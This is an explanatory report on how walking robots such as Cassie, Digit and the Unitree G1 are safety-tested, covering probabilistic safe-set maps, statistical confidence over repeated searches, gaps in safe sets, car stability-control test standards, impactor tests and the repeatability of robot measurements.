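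Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, used a simple model of two legs walking downhill to compare a sampled set with a proven one. They looked for a set of states from which the next step leads back into the set. Their sampled set was ten times as large as one an earlier method had certified mathematically. But from 13,000 random starting points in each set, 1.58 percent of the steps left the sampled set and none left the certified one. Leaving the set doesn't necessarily mean falling. Still, a designer who wants to know everything a robot can do might prefer the larger set, while someone deciding whether it may walk near people should prefer the smaller, certified one.

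The probabilities also depend on the test conditions. Weng and colleagues treat floor friction and the timing of the footsteps as disturbances, so a 2 percent guarantee from tests on one simulated floor doesn't apply to a more slippery one. The fall rate also depends on how often the robot faces each situation. The algorithm draws starting points evenly, so a delivery robot that mostly makes the speed changes it handles worst will fall more often than the map shows.

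### Gaps between the grid points

Testing one state and drawing conclusions about its neighbours is reasonable if small changes at the start lead to small changes later. A system is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a fixed limit on how much it can magnify a small difference in one step. Weng and colleagues assume this in their driving paper, but they point out in their study of walking robots that walking doesn't satisfy it, because a foot that lands slightly early or late can change all the motion that follows.

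The calculation behind the 342 runs still holds despite this, because it depends only on the number of independent draws and not on how the robot moves. But it applies only to the starting points that the algorithm can draw. Suppose a robot falls whenever it is commanded to walk at between 0.45 and 0.55 m/s, perhaps because its legs start to resonate at that pace. If the grid contains commands for 0.4 and 0.6 m/s, the algorithm may never test 0.5. The finished map would then show the whole range as safe, and more runs on the same grid would increase the tester's confidence in the map without revealing the falls.

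In their proof that removing states is not enough, Weng and colleagues recognise that a fall from one state doesn't show that all its neighbours are unsafe. The same reasoning applies to a run without a fall, which doesn't show that all the neighbours are safe.

A finer grid helps, but halving δ multiplies the number of starting points by four in the speed-change test and by eight in the slope test. Drawing starting points from anywhere in the set, instead of only from the grid, would take less computation. The 2 percent limit would then apply to the whole map, though a gap covering less than 2 percent of it could still go unnoticed.

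### Does the confidence hold for the whole search?

The theorem assumes that the tester proposes one set and tests it once. The algorithm instead keeps changing the set until one passes. Each bad set has at most a 0.1 percent chance of passing by luck, but the algorithm may test many bad sets. Over m attempts, the chance that a bad set passes can be as high as mβ.

The study of walking robots refers to the driving paper for its proof. That proof divides the search into two stages. In the first, the set is still changing. In the second, it has settled, so the theorem applies to a single set. The tester can't see when the second stage begins, because a settled set looks the same as a bad set that has passed its recent tests by luck until the next fall. The proof doesn't add up the chances of error over repeated attempts, and neither do the other two papers by Weng and colleagues.

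The following estimate is this report's own. The searches with Digit-HZDRL averaged about 116 failed runs per search. If each failure started a new attempt, there were about 117 attempts, and the chance of accepting a bad set is at most 117 × 0.001, or about 12 percent. The guaranteed confidence for the whole search is then about 88 percent instead of 99.9 percent. The number of attempts is approximate because some consecutive failures don't start a new count, and adding states also resets the count.

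The true confidence is probably much higher than 88 percent, because most of the sets that the algorithm tries early on have almost no chance of passing. A set from which the robot falls in 5 percent of runs would produce 342 clean runs in a row about once in 40 million attempts, so any set that passes wrongly probably has a fall rate just above the 2 percent limit. The five identical maps for each controller also suggest that the searches didn't end by luck, since lucky endings would tend to produce different maps.

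Other researchers have dealt with this problem explicitly. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, prove that the errors add up over repeated attempts and make each attempt harder to pass than the last. When no failures are allowed, their rule for attempt number k requires

(1/ε) · ln(π²k²/(6β))

clean runs. With the values used for the walking robots, this is 371 runs for the first attempt and 847 for the 117th. The permitted chance of error shrinks so quickly from one attempt to the next that the total never exceeds β, however long the search goes on. If the tester knows in advance that there will be at most 117 attempts, it is enough to divide β by 117, which raises the requirement from 342 to 578 runs for every attempt.

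Dietrich and colleagues use a simpler remedy. They stop the search as soon as a set passes, then test that set again on fresh samples and report only the second result. For their walking model, the search stopped once the estimated limit on the escape rate fell to 4 percent. On fresh samples, the limit averaged 4.6 percent over ten trials. The difference is small, but an increase is what one would expect if some sets had passed partly by luck.

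For Digit-HZDRL, a fresh test would have required another 342 runs, or about 55 percent more work. Even if the robot had fallen once in those runs, the tester could still have said with 99.9 percent confidence that the fall rate was at most about 2.7 percent. But the tester can't discard a bad result and repeat the test until a better one comes along, because that would bring back the original problem.

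### Maps of newer humanoids

Walking controllers have improved a great deal since 2022, so the six maps are a poor guide to today's robots. Researchers still often describe new controllers with a single number. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) presents a controller that can stand, walk and run, and also works on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated 30-second runs with varying speed commands, a rate of 2.1 percent. That is close to the limit Weng and colleagues allowed, but for longer runs and a much more capable controller. The rate doesn't show whether the falls were spread over all the commands or came mostly from, say, sharp turns at high speed. In a separate test on slaloms, circles and tight curves, the robot fell in 4.2 percent of runs, so the type of command matters.

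Some newer work does report results state by state. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a humanoid on recordings of human movement, tests a grid of speed commands and pushes in simulation and records whether the robot recovers or falls after each push. The grid shows which combinations are dangerous, as the maps by Weng and colleagues do, but its single results don't establish an upper limit on the probability of falling.

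*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) goes furthest beyond the 2022 maps. It trains a neural network to predict whether a balancing Unitree G1 can still recover from its present state, described by 69 numbers instead of two or three. The state can therefore include much of what Weng and colleagues had to treat as a disturbance. Testing a grid of states would be infeasible, since even two values for each number would give about 590 billion billion starting points. Instead, a second program learns to steer the simulated robot into informative states by shifting its hip movements and pushing its torso with up to 50 newtons.

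The network can predict outcomes for untested states that lie between tested ones, but these predictions may be wrong. To check for errors, the researchers also tested it on states unlike those it had learned from, which they created by pushing a walking robot's pelvis, torso or feet with a constant force of 100 newtons.

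## Gaps and lopsided regions in a walking robot's safe set

Two of Weng and colleagues' maps have shapes that a tester probably wouldn't guess. In one, a robot stays upright when its speed command switches slowly or quickly but falls at the rates in between. In the other, a robot withstands pushes from one side better than from the other, and the weaker side changes with its walking speed. Both maps come from the same simulator and mapping algorithm as before, and again only a fall counts as a failure.

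### A rhythm that makes Cassie fall

Cassie-RPPO and Digit-HZDRL did best in the first speed test, in which each command arrived only after the robot had settled at its current speed. In the rhythm test, the commanded speed jumps back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds the robot can track, at a frequency the tester sets, without waiting for the robot to settle. The state consists of the robot's current speed, the switching frequency, and whether the robot is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

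Digit-HZDRL was unsafe only in some states where it was slowing down. Cassie-RPPO was unsafe across a whole band of intermediate frequencies, whatever its speed and whether or not it was changing speed. In sample runs, the robot follows each change when the command switches slowly, stays at its current speed when the command switches quickly, and falls when the switching frequency is in between.

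A likely explanation is that at these frequencies the robot has already begun to change speed when the opposite command arrives, so it must reverse a manoeuvre for which it is already leaning and stepping. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the detailed causes to fault diagnosis.

Since the band covers every speed, it cuts the safe set into two separate pieces. An operator who jumps straight from slow to fast joystick switching avoids the dangerous frequencies, but one who gradually speeds up the switching passes through them. Weng and colleagues say that the controller Agility Robotics supplied with the real Digit, which it makes, had a similar problem: moving the joystick back and forth frequently could make the robot fall, until a firmware update apparently fixed it. They give no trial counts.

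The safe set has a separate piece at high switching frequencies because only a fall counts as failure. A robot that keeps walking when told to slow down is upright but possibly dangerous. If ignoring a command also counted as failure, this piece would disappear, leaving an upper limit on the switching frequency instead of a gap.

### How car regulators deal with frequency

Weng and colleagues compare the rhythm test with the American test for electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning. A car follows the steering when the driver steers left and right slowly, but goes almost straight when the driver does so extremely fast. One would expect it to lose control at steering speeds in between.

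The comparison is looser than Weng and colleagues suggest. They describe a test of rollover risk at various speeds, but NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) checks whether the car spins, using only one speed (80 km/h) and one steering frequency (0.7 Hz). A machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. The steering angle increases with each run until it reaches 270 to 300 degrees. One second after the wheel is straight, the car's rotation rate must be at most 35 percent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds at most 20 percent. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) includes the same type of test.

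In the runs with larger steering angles, a car of up to 3,500 kilograms must also have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins. Otherwise a car could pass by not responding to the steering wheel, much as Cassie-RPPO stays safe by not responding to fast commands. NHTSA's example is a system that locks both front wheels, which would probably keep the car from spinning but leave the driver unable to steer around anything.

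A test at one frequency would miss a gap like Cassie-RPPO's. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (Federal Register, 2006) reports some evidence that cars don't have such a gap, at least over a narrow range of frequencies. NHTSA tried the manoeuvre on five vehicles with stability control switched off. Four spun at a smaller steering angle at 0.7 Hz than at 0.5 Hz, but the difference was never more than 20 degrees. In a related manoeuvre, changing the frequency between 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 Hz made little difference.

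NHTSA also worried that a fixed steering frequency might favour some cars because of their wheelbase. It therefore tried manoeuvres that timed the steering to each car's own rotation, but dropped them when the cars' natural frequencies turned out not to matter. This is a reasonable case for testing cars at one frequency, but it doesn't apply to walking robots, because the only comparable evidence for them suggests that frequency does matter.

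NHTSA's *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2002) describes a rollover test in which a machine reverses the steering when the vehicle leans furthest. This puts each vehicle close to its own worst case, whatever its resonant frequency, so the tester doesn't have to try many frequencies. A robot tester could similarly reverse the speed command when the robot is accelerating hardest, although that may not be the worst moment to reverse it.

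### Pushes from the left and from the right

In the push test, Cassie-HZDRL walked at a steady speed while a force acted on its torso once every two seconds. The state was the walking speed, the forward-or-backward force and the sideways force. The map is asymmetric between left and right. At 0.2 m/s the robot was more stable against pushes from its left, and at 0.4 m/s it was more stable against pushes from its right.

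To find out why, Weng and colleagues let the robot walk without pushes and measured how far it strayed sideways. Over 20 runs, it mostly drifted left at 0.2 m/s and right at 0.4 m/s, with no clear tendency when it stepped on the spot. The drift was less than 5 centimetres in 10 seconds. At 0.2 m/s the robot covers 2 metres in that time, so it was less than about 1.4 degrees off course, which an observer could easily overlook.

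The explanation makes physical sense, because a push from the left moves the robot to the right, which counteracts a leftward drift, while a push from the right adds to it. At 0.4 m/s the drift is to the right, so the effects are reversed. But only two speeds support the explanation. If the drift had nothing to do with the robot's weaker side, the directions would still match at both speeds one time in four. A better test would be to correct the drift and see whether the weaker side becomes as strong as the other.

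### Are five or ten trials enough?

Weng and colleagues open their paper with an example of each irregularity. They don't name the robot, but the pushes are of the same kind as in the Cassie-HZDRL test. In the first example, only the walking speed changed, not the strength or direction of the push. The robot survived at least 100 trials each at 0 m/s and 0.4 m/s, but fell in two out of five trials at 0.2 m/s. The midpoint between two apparently safe states is therefore unsafe, so the safe set isn't convex.

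In the second example, the robot stayed upright when pushed sideways from its left but fell in half the trials when the same push came from its right.

Five or ten trials are very few. The last column of the table shows what each result implies about the true fall rate, with 95 percent confidence and assuming independent trials.

| Condition | Falls | Trials | True fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push, 0 m/s | 0 | 100 | at most 3% |
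| Fixed push, 0.2 m/s | 2 | 5 | at least 7.6% |
| Fixed push, 0.4 m/s | 0 | 100 | at most 3% |
| 40 N forward or backward, 25 N from the left | 0 | 100 | at most 3% |
| 40 N forward or backward, 25 N from the right | 5 | 10 | at least 22% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the small samples are enough to show a difference. The robot fell twice in the 105 trials at 0 and 0.2 m/s, both times in the five trials at 0.2 m/s. If it were equally likely to fall at either speed, the probability that both falls would be in those five trials is about 1 in 550. For the pushes from the left and right, the corresponding probability is about 1 in 490,000.

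But Weng and colleagues presumably chose these examples because they were striking. Someone who compares several hundred pairs of states should expect to find a 1-in-550 coincidence among them. Selection can't plausibly explain the difference between left and right, but the gap at 0.2 m/s is less certain. Another 20 trials there would have taken less than four minutes of simulated walking. About eight would have ended in a fall if the fall rate were 40 percent, and probably one or none if it were 3 percent.

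The samples are also too small to show how often the robot falls at the middle speed, and whether there is a gap depends on how that rate compares with the one the tester tolerates. If the tester tolerates a fall rate of 5 percent, the data show that 0 and 0.4 m/s are safe and 0.2 m/s is not. At the 2 percent used for the maps, 100 runs without a fall are too few to show that even the outer speeds are safe, because that takes 149 at this level of confidence. A tester who accepted falls in half the runs might find no gap.

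The example also doesn't show that the safe set is in two pieces, as it is in the rhythm test. With weaker pushes, the robot may be safe at every speed between 0 and 0.4 m/s. If so, the unsafe states would be a dent or a hole in a connected set. The robot was walking steadily at each speed, so the trials don't show whether it is dangerous to pass briefly through 0.2 m/s while speeding up.

### A walker with no controller at all

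Weng and colleagues say that learned controllers amplify such irregularities. The irregularities also occur without learning, in the simplest model of walking, which has no controller or motor.

The model consists of two straight legs joined by a hinge at the hip. Almost all the weight is at the hip, and the feet have a tiny mass. On a gentle slope, gravity replaces the energy the model loses each time a foot lands, so it can walk downhill indefinitely. Two numbers describe the start of each step: the angle of the supporting leg and how fast that angle is changing. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to steady walking. If nothing disturbs the model, every state in the basin is safe, because each step leads to another state in the basin.

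Schwab and Wisse mapped this basin in 2001. Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, reproduce the result and explain the method, called cell mapping:

1. Divide the possible starting states into a large number of small cells.
2. Simulate one step from the centre of each cell and note which cell the model lands in.
3. Follow these links from cell to cell until they lead to a fall or to a repeating gait.
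4. Label every cell on the way with that outcome.

On a slope of 0.004 radians, or about a quarter of a degree, the model has a stable gait in which small errors die out over successive steps. But the basin of states that lead to this gait is thin, and its area is only 0.3 percent of what the best possible control of the swinging leg could achieve. From most other states, the model falls forwards or backwards.

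*Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2014) explains why the basin is thin and irregular. The supporting leg behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If it moves slightly too slowly, it never gets past upright, and if it moves too fast, it tips over before the other leg is in place. So only a narrow band of starting states leads to even one complete step.

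Obayashi and colleagues work backwards to find the states that allow two steps, as engineers do for the cart in front of the wall. They take the part of the band that the model can reach after a step and trace it back through the pendulum motion and the impact of the foot to where that step began. This stretches the region and bends it into a V. Repeating the procedure for three steps cuts a slit into the V, and further repetitions can add more slits. A V isn't convex, because the midpoint between its arms lies outside it.

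Okamoto, Aoi and colleagues (2020), in *Fractal mechanism of basin of attraction in passive dynamic walking*, counted the gaps along one straight line through the starting states.

| Starting states from which the model walks | Gaps at slope 0.001 | Gaps at slope 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step | 0 | 0 |
| At least two steps | 1 | 1 |
| At least three steps | 2 | 2 |
| Indefinitely | 4 | Infinitely many |

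The shape a tester finds for the safe set therefore depends on how long each test runs. On the gentler slope, a tester who stopped every run after three steps would find two of the four gaps and call the other two safe. Weng and colleagues' ten-second runs allow many more steps, but a robot could still fall after the run ends.

On the steeper slope, no grid is fine enough to reveal every gap. But the later slits are thinner, so the ones a finer grid misses take up less area, and a random start is less likely to land in one. A limit on the overall fall rate can therefore still make sense, even though nobody could draw the exact edge of the safe set.

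Control can make the basin much larger. Wisse and colleagues added a spring and damper at the hip that move the swinging leg forward quickly and then hold it there. The stiffer the spring, the larger the basin, until it is nearly as large as control of the swinging leg can make it. No such control can keep a model from falling if it starts with too little speed to get past upright. Okamoto and colleagues also report that the slits remained in an earlier study that added a controller modelled on the nerve circuits of the spinal cord.

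The model moves only forwards and backwards, so it can't show a difference between left and right. It does show that the pendulum motion of a walking machine's legs and the impact of its feet can make its safe set irregular. Every two-legged robot has some version of both, so replacing a learned controller with a conventional one doesn't guarantee a simple safe set.

### What this means for choosing test points

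Suppose a manufacturer wants to state the range of speeds at which the robot in the first example withstands the fixed push. The robot passed at −0.2 m/s (walking backwards), 0 m/s (standing still) and 0.4 m/s, and failed at 0.2 m/s. The smallest range that includes every speed at which it passed is −0.2 to 0.4 m/s, which also includes the speed at which it fell. A range that excludes 0.2 m/s must either end below it, which leaves out 0.4 m/s, or start above it, which leaves out −0.2 and 0 m/s. Any convex approximation of a set with a gap either includes unsafe states or leaves out safe ones.

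The manufacturer could instead publish the full range with an exception around 0.2 m/s, or certify the whole range for a weaker push. The exception is more accurate but harder for the user to follow, since a robot in a crowd may have to slow down through the forbidden speeds. Certifying for a weaker push gives a simpler rule, but the manufacturer would have to test that push across the whole range.

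Four speeds are also too few to locate the edges of an exception. The robot might be unsafe only between 0.19 and 0.21 m/s, or almost all the way from 0 to 0.4. A tester could look for the upper edge by trying 0.3 m/s, then 0.25 or 0.35 depending on the result, halving the range each time. Five tests would locate the edge to within 0.01 m/s, but only if there is a single edge between 0.2 and 0.4. If there were several gaps, as in the simplest walker, the search would find only one edge. Treating −0.2 to 0 m/s as one interval is also a guess, because the example includes no speed between them.

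A robot can survive the most extreme setting and still fall in easier ones, though testers often assume it won't. In the rhythm test, Cassie-RPPO survived the fastest switching but fell at some lower frequencies, so a tester who tried only the fastest would have missed those failures and approved it.

In the push test, the robot is weaker against pushes from its right at 0.2 m/s but from its left at 0.4 m/s, so a tester has to try both sides at each speed. Such tests can also be run outside simulation, and *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) reports striking a physical Digit with a pneumatic impactor.

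Chur and colleagues note that safety testing often lacks universal, clearly defined rules. Testers then choose their own test points, and two competent testers with different grids could reach opposite verdicts on the same robot.

### When fewer tests are justified

If small changes in the setting can cause only small changes in the robot's motion, a few measurements can cover all the settings between them, so a tester doesn't have to try every one.

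Suppose a robot falls if its torso tilts by more than 30 degrees. Under a given push, the tilt peaks at 12 degrees when the robot stands still and at 14 degrees when it walks at 0.4 m/s. Suppose also that the peak tilt can't change by more than 50 degrees for each metre per second of walking speed. The worst possible tilt between the two speeds is then (12 + 14 + 50 × 0.4)/2 = 23 degrees, so the robot is safe at every speed in that range. If the limit on the change is 100 degrees instead, the worst possible tilt is 33 degrees, and the two measurements aren't enough to show that the robot is safe. A third measurement of 13 degrees at 0.2 m/s would lower the worst possible tilt to 23.5 degrees.

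This reasoning requires a record of whether the robot fell, a measured margin such as its tilt, and evidence for the limit on how fast that margin can change. Weng and colleagues point out that walking isn't Lipschitz continuous, so it generally has no such limit. A robot that tilts 13 degrees at one speed could therefore fall at a slightly higher speed.

Engineers can still prove that a region is safe despite such jumps if they know where the jumps occur and have equations for them. In *Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots*, Manchester, Tobenkin and colleagues (2010) analysed two simple walkers, a wheel with spokes but no rim and a two-legged model. They treated each impact as a known jump between two stretches of smooth motion, then searched for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that shrinks as the walker returns to its normal gait. If a computer can prove that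 this quantity shrinks throughout a region, every state in the region is safe in the model, including states nobody has simulated. As with the cart, the engineer still has to show that the real robot behaves like the model.

If a robot's body and controller are both symmetric, testers can skip up to half the tests, because the results for a push from one side also apply to the mirrored push and stance. A programmer can make the controller symmetric by having the software treat a push from the right as a push from the left. The software swaps left and right in the sensor readings, calculates the response, and swaps the motor commands back. The drift measurement is an easy way to check for symmetry. A robot that consistently veers to one side on flat ground fails the check, but one that walks straight may still be asymmetric in other ways.

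Cars look symmetric and mostly behave that way. NHTSA had test results for 62 vehicles with stability control. All of them met its proposed criteria when the steering machine turned left first, but one failed when it turned right first. NHTSA expected that the manufacturer could fix this by retuning the system, and the standard requires tests in both directions. NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register that covering all road conditions and phases of driving would take an "immense" number of tests, so it tested one manoeuvre on dry pavement and for the rest specified what equipment the car must have.

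## Striking a real humanoid with a measured impact

Most of the evidence so far about how walking robots respond to pushes comes from simulation. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, which Bowen Weng and three colleagues presented at the ICRA robotics conference in 2024, describes 36 blows to a real Digit. The team used a machine from injury research to test whether it could become standard equipment for testing legged robots.

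### Why a kick is a poor test

Researchers have long demonstrated their robots' balance by pushing them by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, poking them with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls at them. Nobody measures the force in these demonstrations, and it varies each time, so a second laboratory can't repeat the test and a viewer can't tell whether one robot is steadier than another or was just pushed more gently.

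The team wants test equipment to be adaptive, repeatable and fair. Equipment is adaptive if it works on robots of different sizes, including moving ones. It is repeatable if the same setting always produces nearly the same blow, and fair if the blow depends only on the equipment and its setting, not on the robot. A swinging weight is repeatable but not very adaptive, because gravity limits its speed and it works best on small objects that stand still.

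Simulated pushes often don't test robots fairly, because the program typically applies a chosen force for a chosen time, while in a real collision the robot affects both. Suppose a 6.4-kilogram ram arrives at 4 m/s, with a momentum of 25.6 kg·m/s. If the robot's torso stops it in 0.05 seconds, the average force is 512 newtons. If the torso gives way and takes 0.1 seconds to stop it, the average force is 256 newtons, even though the ram arrived with the same momentum. The team therefore describes each blow by the ram's momentum on arrival.

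Momentum is a fair measure as long as everyone uses the same ram. A ram twice as heavy and half as fast has the same momentum but only half the energy. A ram that bounces back, as this one sometimes did, gives the robot more momentum than one that stops on impact. A standard would therefore have to specify the ram's mass and padding as well as its momentum.

### The 36 blows

Compressed air drives the machine's ram along a straight line. Researchers had already used the machine on crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. The air pressure determines the ram's top speed to within 0.1 m/s for speeds between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s. The ram weighs 6.4 kilograms and has a flat face, about 15 by 10 centimetres, which hit the robot from the front at a height of 99 centimetres.

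Foam on the ram and the robot protected the robot's cameras, and a loose tether to an overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the floor. Because it never landed, the team used the operator's observations and the robot's motion data to decide whether each test counted as a fall.

The same Digit ran three controllers while stepping in place. For each, the team started at a pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch and gradually increased it to as much as 95. To protect the robot, they stopped testing a controller if the robot fell twice in a row.

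| Controller | Impacts | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| TM, a conventional whole-body controller | 13 | Withstood 26.376 kg·m/s (4.12 m/s) |
| TL, which plans steps with reinforcement learning | 9 | Recovered at 3.214 m/s, fell at 3.216 m/s |
| AR, an older version of Agility Robotics' own controller | 14 | Fell at 3.89 m/s, recovered at 4.23 m/s, fell at 4.26 m/s |

The team calls TM the "statistically best" controller and compares the blow it withstood with the average straight punch of an Olympic boxer, 26.506 kg·m/s. They plot the falls but don't give each controller's fall count or rate. AR's recovery at 4.23 m/s corresponds to 27.1 kg·m/s, more than TM's figure, so AR would rank above TM by the hardest blow survived.

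The conditions also differed slightly between controllers. AR stands still when its commanded speed is zero, so an operator kept it stepping with small speed commands. The ram hit AR an average of 0.02 seconds after reaching top speed, and TM after 0.07 seconds, because the robot drifted by different amounts. The team allows for this by using the speed at impact.

TL's two results differ by only 0.002 m/s, a fiftieth of the machine's margin of error, so the robot effectively took the same blow twice and fell once. One possible reason is the timing of its steps. The team recorded which foot was on the ground and whether the other was rising or falling, but left this to chance. Because controllers step differently, they consider it unfair to insist on a particular moment. A controller therefore has a probability of falling at each speed, and a single blow is not enough to estimate it well.

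AR recovered from a blow at 4.23 m/s, which was clearly harder than the 3.89 m/s blow that made it fall. The team is right that a harder impact can have a better outcome, but these results don't establish that AR's safe set has a gap. If AR fell half the time at all three speeds, fall, recovery, fall would be as likely as any other sequence. To test for a gap, the team would have had to repeat each blow many times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot falls at most 5 percent of the time at one speed takes 59 blows without a fall, and the whole experiment had 36 blows.

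### What "withstands up to X" leaves out

A pass mark such as "withstands impacts up to 25 kg·m/s" makes sense only if a robot that survives a hard blow will also survive every weaker one. This is a reasonable assumption for a window pane or a helmet, which doesn't react to the blow. But a robot reacts, and a hard shove might trigger a recovery step that a moderate one doesn't, so the robot could stay up after the hard shove and fall after the moderate one.

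In AR, the robot survived a blow of 27.1 kg·m/s but fell after a weaker one of 24.9 kg·m/s, delivered at 3.89 m/s. This makes X ambiguous. It could be the hardest blow the controller survived, 27.1 kg·m/s, or a limit below which the robot never fell, which must be less than 24.9 kg·m/s.

The way a tester searches for X can also hide a gap. A robot might stay up when pushed with 0 to 12 newtons or 18 to 40 newtons, but fall at any force between 12 and 18 newtons or above 40. The tester looks for the limit by *bisection*, halving the range repeatedly as in the earlier search for the edge of an unsafe speed band.

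| Range still in question (N) | Force tested (N) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–48 | 24 | Stays up |
| 24–48 | 36 | Stays up |
| 36–48 | 42 | Falls |
| 36–42 | 39 | Stays up |

The limit must be between 39 and 42 newtons, so the tester reports that the robot withstands up to about 40. Further tests would narrow that range, but the search never returns to forces below 24 newtons, so it can't find the gap there.

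A second tester who starts with a range of 0 to 30 newtons reports a very different limit, about 12 newtons, because the robot falls at 15, stays up at 7.5 and 11.25, and falls at about 13. Both testers used the method correctly, and each found a real edge of the safe set.

Raising the force step by step, as the impactor team did, doesn't reliably reveal the gap. With steps of 6 newtons, the tester tries 12 and then 18, and misses it. With steps of 5 newtons, the tester finds it, because the robot falls at 15 but stays up from 20 to 40. With steps of 2 newtons, the tester finds it only by continuing after the robot falls at 14 and 16. A tester who stops after two falls in a row will report a limit of 12 and never learn that the robot can withstand 40.

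A thorough test takes many pushes. With steps of 5 newtons, the imaginary robot stays up at seven of the forces tested. Repeating each of them 59 times takes 413 pushes, more than 11 times as many as in the whole Digit experiment. If a tester can make only a few pushes, listing the forces tested and the results would be more accurate than giving a single limit.

Single limits are nevertheless common in new standards. The Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They require a top steady walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground without a load, and recommend at most 0.5 m/s near people. E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, says the required figures are minimums, not upper limits. But a minimum top speed doesn't set a standard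 for how well the robot walks at lower speeds. A robot that reaches 1 m/s could still stumble at 0.5 m/s, the speed at which a fall is most likely to hit someone.

### Two runs of the same test can disagree

Even with a good set of test points, two laboratories may get different results for the same robot. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) show this with ISO 9283, the standard for measuring how accurately an industrial arm moves. In their test, the robot moves its hand to various targets and keeps returning to one reference position. The tester records how far the hand ends up from that position each time.

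In three runs of the procedure, a UR10e arm missed by an average of 0.017 millimetres each time, with almost no variation between runs. In three runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid, both the average and the spread differed considerably, even though each run had 250 measurements and the standard recommends only 20 to 50. The results still varied across 200 further runs of 700 measurements each. Some of this variation may come from the robot itself, since a humanoid has to balance while it moves its arm. But a buyer who compares two humanoids using one run each can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

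They found the same problem with NADE, a program that estimates a driverless car's crash risk by importance sampling. They ran the original program in pairs on the same simulated car. Each run continued until its statistics indicated, with 95 percent confidence, that the estimate was within 3 percent of the true risk. Yet the two estimates in a pair often differed significantly.

A confidence level describes how close an estimate is likely to be to the truth, so two estimates can meet it and still differ. If a regulator allows at most 100 crashes per billion test drives, one laboratory might measure 99 and pass the car while another measures 101 and fails it, though both are accurate to within 3 percent.

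Equipment also affects results. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) cites an experiment in which two laboratories ran the same five learning methods on robots that poured, scooped, inserted and zipped. The two laboratories' results differed by about 20 percent.

### Rounding the results so that testers agree

Weng and colleagues propose that testers round their results in a fixed way:

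1. The first tester chooses how far an estimate may be from the true value, γ, and the accepted chance c that it is further away.
2. The tester also chooses β, the accepted chance that two testers will report different results. These choices determine a width α, and the tester divides the range of possible results into bins of that width.
3. Every later tester uses the same bins and takes samples until the estimate meets the accuracy requirement.
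4. Each tester reports the midpoint of the bin that contains the estimate.

The width of the bins is

α = 2γ · [1 − √(1 − (1 − β)/(1 − c)²)].

The parameters chosen for the G1's hand, γ = 0.1 millimetres, c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, give bins 0.189 millimetres wide. Rounding to the midpoint moves a result by at most half a bin, so the reported value should be within 0.195 millimetres of the truth with 95 percent confidence. Two testers should report the same value at least 90 percent of the time.

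In practice the results agreed more often than that. Of 200 repetitions on the G1, 196 gave the same value as the first run. With NADE, 95 of 100 pairs of runs agreed. Results can also agree when testers choose their samples in different ways. In a test of how well a simulated G1 follows speed commands, 40 runs with four different sampling methods all gave an error score of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most efficient method took 442 tests, while plain random sampling took up to 650. On the real robot, two runs a week apart took 240 and 222 tests, and both gave 0.39.

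Rounding can make small differences look larger, though. Weng and colleagues treat the scores of 0.47 and 0.39 as a clear difference between simulation and reality. With their settings, each bin is 0.076 wide, so these scores are apparently the midpoints of neighbouring bins, and the estimates before rounding could differ by hardly anything or by almost 0.15.

### The cost in tests and accuracy

A tester can stop after n samples once

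γ ≥ √(2V·ln(2/c)/n) + 7M·ln(2/c)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the results so far and M is the largest value that a single test can contribute. For the G1's hand, Weng and colleagues set M at 6 millimetres. Even if the hand missed by exactly the same distance every time, so that V was zero, the tester would need 518 samples. The actual runs took about 600, at least 12 times as many as ISO 9283 recommends.

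Weng and colleagues print M² in this formula instead of M. This must be a mistake, because the last term would then be in square millimetres, while γ is in millimetres. Their hand tests fit the corrected formula, but their driving tests apparently don't. With their settings for NADE, the corrected formula requires at least 412,000 simulated drives, while the printed one could allow a tester to stop after 43. They describe the effort as nearly comparable to a European programme of 134 car tests, which suggests they ran far fewer than 412,000 drives. Even with the largest value of M they observed, the minimum would be about 1,400. All their estimates were close to the reference value, but the promised accuracy probably isn't proven for the driving tests.

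Wider bins make agreement more likely but the reported value less accurate. As Weng and colleagues point out, a test that reports the same number regardless of the robot is perfectly repeatable but useless.

They also claim, wrongly, that any fixed set of bins will work. If the true value lies exactly on the edge between two bins, and estimates are equally likely to fall slightly above or below it, two testers will agree only half the time, however many samples they take. The proof avoids this case by placing the edges at random.

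Random edges help, but the bins still have to be wider than the formula gives. Two estimates a distance d apart fall into different bins with probability d/α, if d is less than α. If two testers follow the same procedure and both are within 0.1 millimetres of the truth, their estimates are at most 0.1 millimetres apart on average. To guarantee 90 percent agreement in every case, the bins would have to be 1 millimetre wide, and the reported value could be off by up to 0.6 millimetres instead of 0.195. The narrower bins probably worked for the G1 because its estimates were much closer together than the guarantee required.

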